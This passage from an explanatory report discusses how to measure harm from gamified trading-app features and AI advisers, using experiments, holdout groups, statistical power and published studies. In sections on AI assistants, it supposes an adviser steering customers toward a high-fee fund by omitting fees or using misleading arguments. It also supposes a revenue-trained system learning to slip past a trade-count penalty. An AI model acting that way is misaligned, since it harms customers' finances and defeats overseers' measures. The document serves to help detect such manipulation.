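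An average effect can also be the wrong number for a regulator. In the example, gamification might add eight trades for people who like it and two for people who don't. If the two groups are the same size, the average is still five. But the customers of a real gamified app are mostly people who like gamification, so the average effect on them is closer to eight. Researchers need to record whether people like gamification and report the effect separately for each group.

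A feature can still be harmful when its users are self-selected. A broker might use confetti mainly to attract people who already trade too much, and could earn a lot from it even if it barely changes how anyone trades. That might be a reason to regulate the feature, but it would be weak evidence of manipulation.

The experiment's results for price alerts are relevant to the accurate but uninformative alert discussed earlier. The alerts helped people with accurate beliefs about price trends learn, and reinforced the mistakes of people with wrong beliefs. Some participants tended to sell investments that had gone up and hold those that had gone down, which was a mistake in this setting. They were nearly 32 percent more likely to sell after an alert about a rise than without alerts, and nearly 38 percent more likely to hold after an alert about a fall. Knowledgeable investors were nearly 36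 percent more likely to buy after an alert about a rise.

A study that reported only the average could miss both effects. If an alert causes 30 extra sales by one group and 30 extra purchases by another, the net effect on buying is zero, although the alert changed 60 decisions. To find out whose reasoning the alert worsened, an investigator would have to ask customers what they believed about prices before the alert, then compare its effect on those who were right with its effect on those who were wrong.

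The experiment's main weakness is that volunteers in an artificial market do not risk their savings or use the app for years. The FCA's *Digital engagement practices*, an earlier experiment with over 9,000 consumers, has the same weakness. The 5% estimate could be too low for a real app if rewards gradually build a habit, or too high if people tire of confetti within a week.

### Using the dates of app updates

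Researchers who can't assign features themselves can still get evidence from real trading by studying what happens when a broker introduces one. A simple before-and-after comparison is risky because trading changes for many other reasons. In the first four months of 2021, during the excitement over GameStop shares, British customers opened more than a million accounts with four trading apps. A feature launched that January would have seemed successful even if it had no effect. Waiting for the excitement to pass isn't safe either, because American retail trading reached new highs in January 2023, after GameStop and other "meme stocks" had mostly dropped out of the news (Tierney, 2023).

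An event study improves on this by combining many launches on different dates, since a single market craze cannot coincide with all of them. Yelagin's *Three Essays in Gamification, Innovation, and Cybersecurity* (2025) examines 142 gamification features that 17 large American brokers added to their apps. Retail traders earned lower and more volatile returns after the features were introduced. LeCompte's *Stock Trading as a Game* reports that Yelagin's data covered 1,419 app updates and trading in 1,404 stocks from 2018 to 2021, and that retail traders' cumulative return was 28 percent lower for gamification updates than for bug fixes. Bug fixes are a sensible control because they also require a new version of the app but don't give customers new features.

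The rest of the market benefited. Market makers risk losing money when they trade with someone better informed, and they call orders "toxic" when this happens often. Yelagin found that gamification made retail orders less toxic, which reduced market makers' costs and risks. In *Gamification of Stock Trading*, a published discussion of an earlier version of the paper, the economist Kovbasyuk (2024) adds that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. A regulator who looked only at the health of the market might therefore welcome features that left retail traders worse off.

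Less toxic orders are also weak evidence about customers' reasoning, because they suggest that people were trading on less information. But customers might have made the same well-informed trades as before and added some for fun, without thinking any less clearly about their main investments.

The weakest part of the study is how it identifies gamification. Kovbasyuk quotes Yelagin's rule, which counts an update as potentially gamified if its description contains words such as "design", "color", "font", "notification", "reward" or "leaderboard". This rule would count a more readable font but miss confetti that the broker described as "various improvements". If these errors were random, they would probably make the measured effect too small. They would be more serious if brokers tended to redesign their apps when they launched a risky product or a big advertising campaign, because the measured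 effect would then include the effects of the product or campaign.

Kovbasyuk raises two further doubts. Yelagin identified retail trades by their prices, which often include a fraction of a cent, and this method may miss some kinds of retail trade. The mix of traders may also have changed, with younger or less sophisticated people joining later. Gamification did not increase the number of retail traders in the study, but who they were could still have changed. If 1,000 beginners replaced 1,000 experienced investors, average returns could fall without any individual trading worse. A broker could check for this by following the same customers through an update, but someone with only market prices could not.

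Moss (2022), in *How Do Brokerages' Digital Engagement Practices Affect Retail Investor Information Processing*, reduced this problem by studying Robinhood's automatic notifications, which told customers when a stock they owned had risen or fallen 5 percent during the day. A stock up 4.9 percent is in nearly the same position as one up 5.1 percent, but only the second triggers a notification. Moss studied what happened within the day around these moments and found that the notifications had a significant effect. The comparison covers such a short time that the mix of customers can hardly have changed.

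This design depends on nothing else happening at 5 percent, but a news site might use the same threshold because it is a round number. Researchers can check by looking at customers of brokers that send no alert at that point, whose trading should not jump. Even if the design passes this test, it measures only the effect of a single notification on people who already own the stock, not the effect of a year of notifications on a beginner.

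### Choosing a control for an AI assistant

AI assistants have the same selection problem as apps. Robinhood released Cortex to subscribers to its paid tier, who probably differ from other customers in wealth and interest in trading. Assistants also have a second problem, because people choose when to consult them. A customer who is already thinking of selling a stock may ask about it and then sell, so we would expect more trades on days with a conversation even if the assistant had no influence. Comparing customers with their own behavior on other days would not solve this second problem.

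Random assignment solves both problems, but the researchers still have to decide what the control group gets. This is harder for an assistant than for confetti, which they can switch off. An assistant combines facts, a selection of which ones to mention, persuasive or neutral wording, and possibly a goal set by its operator. Each possible control removes a different combination of these.

Suppose the broker earns more from fund A in the earlier example, where A is worse value than B because of its fees. The broker's assistant has instructions to favor A and tends not to mention fees. Researchers randomly assign customers to this assistant or to one of four controls, then record how many choose A. With the broker's assistant, 34 percent do. The figures in the table are invented to show how much the choice of control can matter.

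| Control | Customers choosing fund A | Apparent effect of the broker's assistant | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 33% | 1 point | Does offering the assistant change choices overall? |
| Static page with the returns and fees of both funds | 24% | 10 points | Does the assistant lead to different choices than plain information would? |
| The same AI without the broker's goal | 22% | 12 points | What does the broker's goal add? |
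| An AI giving the same facts neutrally | 30% | 4 points | What does the way the assistant presents its facts add? |

A broker that reported only the comparison with no AI could truthfully say that its assistant had almost no effect. Without the assistant, many customers pick the expensive fund because they don't look up the fees. The assistant may clear up some of their confusion while also steering them toward that fund, so that the two effects nearly cancel out. This comparison helps show whether customers would be better off without the assistant, but a small difference doesn't show that the assistant is honest.

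The static page is easy to produce, and anyone can inspect it. But it differs from a conversation in many ways besides the broker's goal. People may skim a page, while an assistant can answer their questions and hold their attention. Any of these differences could produce a ten-point gap, and even an honest assistant might lead people to choose differently than a page would.

The most direct way to find out what the broker's goal does is to remove only that goal. If the goal is a line in the prompt, the broker can delete the line. If it came from training, the broker needs an earlier version of the model or has to train another one with a different score, which an outside investigator usually cannot do. This comparison can also miss manipulation that has nothing to do with the goal. If the underlying model flatters customers into overconfidence, both versions will do so and the comparison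 will show no difference.

Comparing the broker's assistant with an AI that gives the same facts neutrally isolates the effect of presentation, such as urgency, flattery or the order of the facts. It doesn't measure the effect of leaving facts out. If the broker's assistant omits the fees, the neutral AI must omit them too, so a selective adviser could appear nearly harmless. Researchers also have to decide what neutral means, since some fact has to come first. They can randomize the order, and keep the conversations about as long as the originals so that users get the same extra attention.

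The last two controls are most informative together. In the example, 22 percent choose A when the AI has no goal, 30 percent when it neutrally presents the facts that the broker's assistant selected, and 34 percent with the broker's assistant itself. So the selection of facts accounts for eight of the 12 points and the presentation for four. When manipulation is suspected, these two controls are better than no AI or a static page, though a no-AI group is still worth including to measure the assistant's overall effect. Researchers should name their main comparison before they see any results, because otherwise a company could run all four controls and publish the one-point difference.

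### Holdout groups in deployed products

Most tests inside companies are short. A broker that tests two notifications for a day and keeps the better one learns which got more people to trade that day, but not how fifty rounds of such tests affect a customer over a year. If each round raised trading by 1 percent and the effects compounded, the total increase would be about 64 percent. But some gains would fade as people got used to the new wording, and others might grow as people formed habits.

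A company can measure the total effect of a feature, or of a whole set of features, with a holdout group. It randomly chooses a small share of customers, perhaps 1 percent, and withholds the feature or set from them for months or years while everyone else receives each new version. It then compares the two groups' trades, losses and understanding of what they bought. For an AI assistant, the holdout group could have no assistant, or one that never receives the changes made to increase trading. The company would still have to update the prices and product details that assistant uses, because otherwise the comparison would partly measure harm from out-of-date information.

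A holdout group has to be large enough to detect the effects that matter. Suppose a broker has 500,000 customers, with 5,000 of them in the holdout group, and about 7 percent of customers have a large loss, as on the low-DEP apps in Britain. The minimum detectable effect is usually defined as the smallest true effect that a study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting. It is about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the groups. Here the standard error is roughly √(0.07 × 0.93 / 5,000), or 0.36 percentage points, so the minimum detectable effect is about one point. The broker would almost certainly detect an effect of 4.8 points but could easily miss one of 0.8 points. It would need about 8,000 people in the holdout group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the smaller effect.

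Customers who leave can bias the comparison. If a feature leads some people to lose heavily and close their accounts, the remaining users may appear to have done better than the holdout group. The company should count everyone it assigned, including those who left, and try to find out how those who left fared. Customers also influence each other. Someone without the popularity list may still hear about a popular stock from a friend who has it, which makes the list's measured effect smaller than its real one.

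Gathergood and colleagues asked the firms in their study for any tests of whether DEPs caused the trading and losses under investigation, but none of the firms had run one by the end of December 2022. A broker that already tests its notifications on random groups could begin by excluding one group from all later rounds and recording that group's losses as well as its trades.

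## What trading frequency can and cannot show

Most studies of trading apps count trades, which brokers already record. A researcher can see within minutes whether a notification raised the number of trades, but might wait years to learn whether it cost anyone money, because share prices vary too much to quickly tell good decisions from bad ones.

Frequent trading is also associated with poor returns. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4 percent a year, while the average household earned 16.4 percent and the market returned 17.9 percent. Barber and Odean thought overconfidence could explain the heavy trading. Their comparison is open to selection effects because households chose how much to trade, but people still use frequency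 as a proxy for harm. BNN Bloomberg (2026), for example, warned that gamification can increase trading frequency, "which is often linked to lower long-term returns".

### The condition a proxy has to meet

The number of trades is a proxy outcome, something easy to measure that stands in for the harm that matters. A proxy is reliable only if the feature's effect on harm runs through it. If confetti harms customers only by getting them to trade more, and each extra trade costs them about $5, then counting the extra trades tells us the harm. More generally:

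change in harm = (extra trades × average harm per extra trade) + harm caused in other ways

An experiment that counts trades measures only the first quantity on the right. A rise in trading can be mistaken for harm when the extra trades are harmless or useful. The feature can also harm users while the count stays flat or falls, if it changes what they buy or how much they stake.

A trade that a feature adds may also do more or less harm than the average trade in Barber and Odean's comparison of households that traded a lot with households that traded little. The feature might prompt trades that are more impulsive than the ones its users were already making, or it might just get them to act sooner on a sensible plan.

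### The cost of an extra trade

In the 1990s, most of the harm from frequent trading came from its cost. *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns* (Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha, 2019) quotes a passage from Barber and Odean reporting that active and inactive households earned nearly the same returns before costs. After costs, the least active earned 18.5 percent a year, about seven points more than the most active. Buying and later selling a stock cost about 3 percent in commissions and 1 percent in the bid-ask spread, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More Fuel for the Buy-and-Hold Idea*.

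Many brokers have since stopped charging commissions on shares, which substantially reduced retail investors' total costs, according to a study publicized by East Carolina University (2024). Buying and selling a share at a zero-commission broker still cost between 0.07 and 0.46 percent on average, according to research summarized by My Money Blog. Someone who replaced a whole portfolio twice a year would have lost about 8 percent of its value to costs in the 1990s, but would lose between 0.14 and 0.92 percent at the newer rates. The 1990s results are therefore a poor guide to what an extra share trade costs today. This conclusion does not extend to options, because their spreads are usually wider.

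Low returns after costs are also weak evidence of bad reasoning. Bonaparte and colleagues built a model of households that hold correct beliefs and trade between stocks and bonds when their income or wealth changes. As with real households, the simulated households that traded more earned less after costs. Someone who sells shares to pay bills after losing a job pays a commission and earns a lower return, but the sale may still be the right decision. However, the model leaves out switches from one stock to another, which are the trades that a list of popular stocks is most likely to encourage.

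Anginer, Han and Yıldızhan (2025), in *Do Individual Investors Ignore Transaction Costs?*, found further evidence that ordinary investors pay attention to costs. In records from the same American broker, households were 40 percent less likely to sell the tenth of stocks that were most expensive to trade than otherwise similar stocks that were cheaper to trade. The researchers found almost the same result in Finland. Investors who take account of costs can still trade too much, so their losses alone don't show that they overlooked the costs.

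Two changes in the price of trading show how much the harm of an extra trade can vary. In 2019 the broker eToro removed a 0.8 percent fee on unleveraged share trades in certain countries. Even-Tov, So and colleagues (2023) used data on more than 160,000 customers to compare affected trades with unaffected ones. The number of trades rose by over 30 percent, and customers' portfolios became more diversified. Returns before fees did not change, so the additional trading seems to have done little harm, and returns after fees improved because customers no longer paid the fee.

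In April 2017, Taiwan halved its tax on day trades, in which someone buys and sells the same stock within a day. Chicago Booth Review's *The High Price of Cheaper Stock Trades* (2026) describes Ching-Tse Chen and Ming-Jen Lin's study of 14,000 accounts that had been used for day trading. Day-trading volume rose by 30 percent, about as much as trading on eToro did. The tax cut should have raised portfolio returns by more than 1 percent, but they fell by 0.8 percent. Investors with the smallest accounts, who typically lost money on each trade, increased their day trading by 45 percent, compared with 22 percent for those with the largest accounts. People also seemed to trade less carefully, for example by placing more orders at round-number prices and neglecting open orders.

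An increase in trading of about 30 percent therefore left one group of investors better off and another worse off. Neither study tested an engagement feature, and lower costs give people a real reason to trade more, which a feature like confetti does not. But since the same increase can have opposite results, we can't assume that a feature is harmful just because it raised trading by 30 percent.

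Robinhood's automatic price alerts are a closer match. Moss found that they raised retail trading by at least 25 percent in the next fifteen minutes. People mostly sold after a rise and bought after a fall. To see whether this trading was worse informed, Moss tested how well the balance of retail purchases and sales predicted the following week's returns. The balance predicted returns slightly better after alerts about rises and no differently after alerts about falls. Moss concluded that the alerts had no meaningful effect on how informed retail trading was. This result is an average, so it could hide opposite effects on different customers.

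### Features that change what people buy

The clearest evidence that engagement features can raise trading is an experiment in the Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022). The researchers gave 2,430 Canadians, over half of them investors, $10,000 each in play money to trade six fictitious stocks over seven simulated weeks. Participants could earn up to $1.70 depending on their final balance. One group also received 100 points for every purchase or sale, with 1,200 points worth one cent, so even the busiest trader could earn only about eight cents from them. This group made 39 percent more trades than the control group.

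The points changed behavior, but the experiment could not show that they harmed anyone. Trading was free in the simulation, and the groups' average final balances were similar, ranging from $12,395 to $12,516. The Commission's concern about harm rested on earlier research such as Barber and Odean's, in which trading costs caused most of the harm. It is also unclear whether the points worsened anyone's reasoning. A trade earned a twelfth of a cent and took only a few taps, so even a participant with no opinion about the stocks had a small reason to make it, though a customer who has to pay the spread usually would not.

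Counting trades can miss a feature's effect on which stocks people trade. In the same experiment, a third group saw a list of three "top traded" stocks each week. They traded no more often than the control group, but put 50 percent of the value of their trades into the listed stocks, compared with 44 percent in the control group. This result was exploratory and came from a market with only six stocks, but the Ontario Securities Commission also cites research linking this kind of herding among Robinhood customers with poor returns.

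In October 2024 the Commission published a follow-up, *Gamification Revisited*, which used a similar simulation with 3,509 participants. It tested a leaderboard, a social feed, the option to copy a successful trader, and a table of how many people were buying and selling each stock. The researchers expected all four to increase trading, but none did.

| Feature | Effect on number of trades | Effect on share of volume in promoted stocks |
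|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | 14 percent lower | Not applicable: it promoted no stocks |
| Social feed | 11 percent lower, not statistically significant | 12 percent higher |
| Copy trading | No significant change | 18 percent higher |
| Table of other people's trades | No significant change | No significant change |

The social feed and copy trading seem to have led people to replace other trades with trades in the promoted stocks. Copying might have a larger effect on a real platform, where customers can do it automatically, than in the experiment, where participants had to enter each trade by hand.

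The leaderboard reduced trading by about 2.5 trades from an average of 18, but it may not have calmed everyone down. Participants near the top and bottom of the leaderboard traded less than those in the middle, so the average may hide different reactions. All six stocks also carried similar risks, so the researchers could not tell whether a leaderboard would push people toward riskier ones. They cite a laboratory experiment in which a leaderboard did increase risk-taking. If the same happened on a real app, a leaderboard could reduce the number of trades while making each one riskier.

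Notifications can affect how much risk users take as well as how often they trade. *Attention Triggers and Investors' Risk-Taking* (Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam, 2020) studied a broker that sold contracts for difference and let customers choose the leverage for each trade, up to ten times the money they put down. In February 2017 the broker began sending messages about large price changes, runs of rises or falls, and upcoming earnings reports. The researchers compared customers who received a message about a stock with others who traded the same stock at the same time without one, and adjusted for differences in their earlier leverage.

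The messages increased trading in the stock and raised leverage by 19 percentage points. On average, a customer who would otherwise have used $100 to take a $500 position would take a $519 position instead. The effect was stronger for men, younger people and those with less trading experience. A count of trades would not have shown that positions were larger. Arnold and colleagues found no measurable effect on the returns of individual trades, and did not test whether frequent messages reduced customers' returns over the long run.

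### An AI adviser that adds one trade

The most serious failures of an AI adviser may barely affect the number of trades. Suppose a customer has $50,000 and needs $40,000 of it next year for a deposit on a house. The adviser talks her into putting the $40,000 into one volatile stock. The broker's log shows one extra purchase. If the stock falls 30 percent, she loses $12,000. Buying and selling $500 of shares a hundred extra times would cost her between $35 and $230 at the zero-commission rates above, ignoring any gains or losses on the shares. Her purchase would have been unsuitable even if the stock had gone up, because a fall could have left her without enough for the deposit.

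A large experiment could easily miss this. Suppose a broker randomly gives 5,000 customers the adviser and 5,000 a neutral version, and monthly trades per customer have a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2/5,000), or 0.4 trades, so the minimum detectable effect is about 1.1 trades. If the adviser persuades 2 percent of customers to make one such purchase, the average rises by only 0.02 trades, and the broker could truthfully report no significant increase in trading.

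The experiment would probably detect a difference if it measured what customers owned. Suppose 5 percent of customers in the neutral group have more than half their money in one stock, and the adviser raises that share to 7 percent. With the same 10,000 customers, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.3 percentage points, so the experiment would very likely detect the two-point increase.

An adviser can also do harm by preventing a trade. If it uses misleading arguments to talk a customer out of leaving an expensive fund, the trade count goes down. The count also goes down if it persuades someone to make one large purchase instead of five small ones. If a company trains a system to raise revenue but penalizes extra trades, the system may learn to recommend bigger purchases or more expensive products, which bring in money without raising the count.

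Trading frequency can overstate how often a customer makes decisions when an AI agent places the orders, since one instruction can produce hundreds of them. A customer who asks an agent to buy $10 of a broad fund every hour has made one decision, but the log may show more trades than that customer made by hand in ten years. Researchers should count the customer's decisions separately from the agent's orders.

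### When more trading is good

For someone who has never invested, the first trade may be the most useful. Suppose an assistant explains index funds (which hold a broad range of shares) to 1,000 people whose long-term savings earn no interest, and 300 of them buy a fund for the first time. The assistant has caused 300 extra trades, and many of the buyers are probably better off. But even a sensible first investment can be a mistake for someone with high-interest debts, so an investigator needs to know about the person's finances as well as the product.

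Rebalancing, which means trading to restore a planned mix of investments, is another good reason to trade. A customer starts with $6,000 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, and wants to keep 60 percent in shares. If the shares rise by 50 percent and the bonds don't change, the portfolio is worth $13,000, with 69 percent in shares. Selling $1,200 of shares and buying bonds with the money restores the original mix. An assistant that reminds the customer to do this causes two extra trades and reduces the customer's risk.

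The Ontario Securities Commission suggests that apps could use the same techniques to encourage deposits, diversification and investor education. Points for diversifying might well increase trading, but whether they helped customers would depend on what the customers owned afterwards and what the changes cost them.

### Measures to record alongside frequency

An experiment on a trading app should record the number of trades and several measures of their effects. The FCA's 2024 experiment, for example, measured risk, diversification and uninvested money as well as trading volume. The table lists five companion measures that a broker could calculate from its own records.

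| Measure | Calculation | What it can catch | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Value traded divided by average portfolio value | A few very large trades | Selling to pay for a house, or other planned changes |
| Concentration | Sum of the squared shares of the portfolio in each investment | An adviser steering someone into a single stock | A broad fund counts as one investment unless researchers look at what it holds |
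| Leverage | Size of the position divided by the money put down | Larger bets after a notification | It misses the risk of volatile shares bought without borrowing |
| Promoted share | Value traded in promoted assets divided by all value traded | Steering by a list, feed or adviser | People may have wanted those assets anyway |
| Night trading | Share of orders placed between, say, midnight and 5 a.m. local time | Possible impulsive or compulsive use | Shift work, foreign markets and automated orders |

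A simple count gives a $10 trade the same weight as a $40,000 one, and turnover corrects this. In a $50,000 portfolio, forty trades of $10 make turnover 0.8 percent, while one trade of $40,000 makes it 80 percent. But turnover cannot distinguish buying a broad fund from buying one stock, so it should be reported with concentration. A portfolio split equally among four stocks has a concentration of 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and a portfolio with only one stock has a concentration of 1. High concentration is not always a sign of a mistake. Anginer and colleagues treated concentrated portfolios as one sign of financial sophistication, because earlier research had found that some investors who held them were better at picking stocks.

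For an AI adviser, the promoted share should include every product the adviser recommends, including those it mentions favorably without telling the customer to buy. A higher share than in the control group shows that the adviser influences customers, but not that it manipulates them, since they may be following good advice.

Night trading has the least evidence behind it of the five. Neither Ontario experiment could measure it, because participants went through all the simulated weeks in one sitting. It is probably most useful to compare customers' night trading with their own past habits. Someone who has always traded after a late shift is less worrying than someone who began trading at 3 a.m. after the app introduced a new notification. The measure should exclude orders from agents, because an agent can trade while its owner sleeps.

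Using more measures also creates more chances of a false alarm. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5 percent of the time when the feature had no effect. If a broker tests five features that have no effect on five measures each, it should expect about one false alarm among the 25 results. The Ontario Securities Commission used a stricter threshold of 1.25 percent because it made four comparisons of trading frequency. The social feed's 11 percent reduction did not count as significant, because a difference at least that large would occur 4 percent of the time if the feed had no effect. A broker testing an adviser could choose concentration as its main measure in advance, and treat a surprising result on another measure as a reason to run another experiment.

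## Measuring losses

If extra trades are a worry because they cost customers money, researchers can measure customers' losses instead of counting trades. Losses measure the harm more directly, but luck can easily hide that harm.

### An experiment in which trading was a mistake

In June 2024 the FCA published the results of an online experiment with 9,140 people in the United Kingdom, about half of whom used trading apps. Each participant received 50p in real money, shown as 10,000 "experimental pounds", and divided it among nine fictional investments. They could then trade for five minutes, each representing a year, and kept any gains.

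The researchers designed the market so that trading did not pay. All nine investments had the same expected growth, 4 percent a minute or about 22 percent over the session, and past prices did not predict future ones. The first allocation was free, but every later trade cost 2 percent of its value. Participants could also leave the trading screen and copy out short strings of letters and numbers for 1p each, which was 2 percent of their stake. To earn as much as possible, they should have invested everything at the start, left it alone and spent the five minutes transcribing. Selling was a mistake, but someone who had already sold might sensibly buy back, because cash did not grow.

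The researchers randomly assigned people to a plain app or to an app with one extra feature. One version flashed prices red or green as they moved. Another showed notifications such as "Is it time to buy or sell? Company F had recent gains!" every 15 seconds, on both the trading and transcription screens. A third had a leaderboard of traders from an earlier pilot. In the fourth, purchases earned points toward a £10 prize draw. The draw was worth about 0.1p per person on average, a tenth of the pay for one transcription.

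| Feature | Change in trades (plain app: 13.6) | Change in trading return (plain app: 22.3%) | Change in transcriptions (plain app: 15.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing prices | 0.0 | −1.0 points | −1.1 |
| Notifications | +1.5 | −1.3 points | −3.8 |
| Leaderboard | +0.6 | 0.0 points | −2.2 |
| Points and prize draw | +1.6 | +1.0 points | −3.1 |

Notifications raised the number of trades by 11 percent, and the prize draw raised it by 12 percent. The other two features had no statistically significant effect on the number of trades, although people with the leaderboard bought 6 percent more shares. All four features significantly reduced the number of transcriptions, but none significantly changed trading returns.

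In the Ontario experiments trading was free, so extra trades might have done no harm. Here, extra trades were mistakes for anyone who wanted the money, and the features gave people no information that could improve their choices. These results are therefore better evidence than Ontario's that a feature can worsen decisions. But people on the plain app also made 13.6 trades on average, so the features did not cause most of the mistaken trading.

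None of the features led to a significantly riskier final portfolio, but two of them changed what people traded. On the plain app, 36 percent of trades were in the riskiest investments. This share was 3.5 percentage points higher with notifications and 2 points higher with the prize draw. The FCA's summary gives the increase from notifications as 8 percent, but its results chapter gives 10 percent, which matches 3.5 points on a base of 36. The notifications mentioned only medium-risk and high-risk investments, which may explain part of the increase.

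### Who reacted most

The researchers also asked three questions about interest, inflation and diversification. They classed people who got at most one right, about 13 percent of the sample, as having low financial literacy. The table gives the change in trades for each group, calculated from the FCA's regression results.

| Feature | Low literacy | Medium or high literacy | Women | Men | Under 35 | 35 and over |
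|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing prices | +16% | −2% | +3% | −4% | +6% | −5% |
| Notifications | +23% | +9% | +17% | +4% | +17% | +6% |
| Leaderboard | +28% | +1% | +9% | −1% | +8% | +1% |
| Points and prize draw | +28% | +10% | +18% | +6% | +13% | +12% |

The leaderboard had no significant effect on trades overall, but it seems to have raised trading by more than a quarter among the people who knew least about investing. That estimate is imprecise because each group had only about 230 such people, and the true increase could plausibly be between 10 and 49 percent.

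The gap between people with low and higher literacy was statistically significant for flashing prices and the leaderboard. The gap between women and men was significant for notifications and the prize draw, and the gap between age groups was significant only for flashing prices. The FCA made 24 such comparisons for trading frequency, including some by income, financial resilience and gambling-like behavior, and did not adjust for the number of tests. We would expect about one of the 24 to be significant by chance, but five were, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them.

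The result for age and risk may be due to chance. According to the FCA, every feature made the final portfolios of people under 35 riskier relative to those of older people. The four differences are almost the same size, even for flashing prices, which had little effect on anything else. All four comparisons use the same control group, in which older participants held riskier portfolios than younger ones. If that difference was a fluke, it would have produced all four results.

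Women made about two more trades than men on average, but their returns were 1.9 percentage points higher. The FCA suggests that men's returns were lower because they bought more shares in total and left more of their money in cash. A researcher who used the number of trades as a proxy for loss would have concluded that women did worse.

### Why no trading loss appeared

The features that increased trading did not significantly reduce returns. The FCA attributed this to random prices and the short session. It did not calculate how many participants it would have needed to detect a loss, but its figures allow a rough estimate.

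Across all participants, each additional trade was associated with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower. Notifications added about 1.5 trades, so we would expect them to reduce returns by about 0.15 points. But returns had a standard deviation of about 28.6 points, about 190 times the expected loss, mostly because some people happened to hold investments that soared and others happened to hold investments that crashed.

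Statistical power is the chance that a study will find an effect of a given size. By the usual standard, a difference between two groups is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that threshold 80 percent of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Adding the two numbers gives the 2.8 standard errors used earlier for the minimum detectable effect. With n people in each group, the standard error here is 28.6 × √(2/n), and setting 2.8 times this equal to 0.15 gives:

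n = 2 × (2.8 × 28.6 / 0.15)² ≈ 570,000

The FCA would have needed about 570,000 people in each group to detect the expected loss, but it had about 1,830. With groups of that size, the smallest effect it could detect was about 2.6 points, or 17 times the expected loss.

If notifications cost people 0.15 points, the experiment had only about a 5 percent chance of finding a significant difference in returns, about the same as the chance of a false alarm if they cost nothing. There was also a 44 percent chance that people who received notifications would do better than the control group. The actual estimate was a loss of 1.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.6. The result is compatible with a loss 20 times as large as the expected one, so it doesn't show that notifications were harmless.

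The figure of 0.15 points is uncertain because it comes from comparing people who chose how much to trade, so a selection effect could distort it. People who received notifications also held an extra 2.8 percent of their stake in cash at the end. They would have lost about 0.1 points if that money was idle for the last minute and 0.6 points if it was idle throughout. Even if we add 0.6 points, the researchers would have needed more than 20,000 people in each group to detect the loss.

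A longer study would need far fewer people. If the same people took part in 100 sessions and the notifications had the same effect each time, the expected loss would be 100 times as large. The standard deviation would be only ten times as large, because good and bad luck would partly cancel out, so about 5,700 people in each group would be enough. This is another advantage of keeping a holdout group for a year over testing a notification for a day.

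### The cost of attention

The experiment did detect one financial loss, in the pay from transcribing. People who received notifications completed 3.8 fewer transcriptions than the control group, which cost them 7.7 percent of their stake, about 50 times the expected loss from their extra trades. The loss in transcription pay was 6.2 percent with the prize draw, 4.4 percent with the leaderboard and 2.3 percent with flashing prices. Transcription pay varied between people almost as much as trading returns did, but the experiment could detect the effect on pay because it was so much larger than the effect on returns.

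Economists call this an opportunity cost, the value of what someone gives up by doing something else. The control group made about 15p from transcribing and 11p from investing, so the missing transcriptions reduced the earnings of people who received notifications by about 15 percent. Measuring only their investments would have left out this loss.

Some of that 15 percent may not be harm. Some people may have enjoyed trading more than copying out letters, and thought the fun was worth a few pence. The notifications also appeared on the transcription screen, so they may have slowed people's typing without tempting them to trade. But the extra attention did not go into learning about the investments. None of the features made people open the pages on risk and past performance significantly more often, and people who saw flashing prices opened them 10 percent less often.

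Attention is harder to price outside the laboratory. A customer who spends ten extra minutes a day on a trading app gives up about 60 hours a year. At £12 an hour that would be about £730, but few people would have spent those minutes on paid work. It is more honest to report the hours and ask a sample of customers what they would otherwise have done with the time.

### Taking luck out of the measurement

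Researchers can also estimate what a customer's decisions cost on average, whatever prices did afterwards. In the FCA's market the calculation is simple:

expected cost = fees paid + growth missed on money left in cash

Suppose a participant sold investments worth 2,000 experimental pounds two minutes before the end and kept the cash. The fee was 40 pounds and the expected growth on the money was about 163, so the expected loss from selling was about 2 percent of the original stake, even if the investments then crashed and the participant was glad to have sold.

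An experiment needs far fewer people to detect losses when its measure leaves out luck. The FCA's experiment was large enough to detect 1.5 extra trades, so it would probably also have detected their cost if the researchers had added up the fees each person paid.

In a real market, fees can be a small part of the loss. Patankar and Rath (2026) studied derivatives trading for India's markets regulator, SEBI, in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share. Individuals in the study lost about ₹917 billion in the year to March 2026, including about ₹248 billion, or 27 percent, in transaction costs. Counting only those costs would miss nearly three quarters of the loss. To capture the rest, we need to know whether people bought the wrong things or paid too much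 for them.

### Comparing returns with a benchmark

A benchmark is the return a customer could have earned on another investment, often the whole market. If a stock rises 5 percent in a month when the market rises 8 percent, its abnormal return is −3 percent. Subtracting the market's return removes the luck that all investors share, but not the luck of holding one company's stock rather than another's.

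Barber, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, used this method on the stocks that Robinhood customers rushed to buy. Their data showed how many customers held each stock between May 2018 and August 2020. Each day, they ranked the stocks with at least 100 holders by the percentage increase in holders and counted the top 0.5 percent as buying rushes. This gave them 4,884 rushes, or about nine a day. Over the next 20 trading days, these stocks returned 4.7 percent less than the market on average (the version published in 2022 gives the same figure), and almost two thirds of them did worse than the market. Returns were lower after more extreme rushes. The average abnormal return over the following month was −1.8 percent after the number of holders rose by at least 10 percent, and −19.6 percent after it rose by at least 750 percent.

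The researchers used three Robinhood outages in 2020 to help test whether its customers were unusually drawn to stocks in the news. On March 2 the app was down for almost the whole trading day, while customers of other brokers could trade as usual. Retail investors' share of trading fell by 0.7 percentage points across all stocks, or 6 percent of its normal level. In the 50 stocks most likely to attract attention, it fell by 4.9 points, or 28 percent. Robinhood's customers were therefore especially active in those stocks, but the outage doesn't show how much of this was due to the app's design and how much to the kind of people who use it.

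Better evidence about the design comes from the app's "Top Movers" list, which showed the 20 stocks with the largest price changes but left out companies worth less than $300 million. Barber and colleagues compared companies just above this limit with companies just below it that had similar price changes. More Robinhood customers bought the ones above the limit. The list is the only obvious reason for buying to jump at exactly $300 million, and the researchers found no jump at $250 million, where companies on both sides were left off the list.

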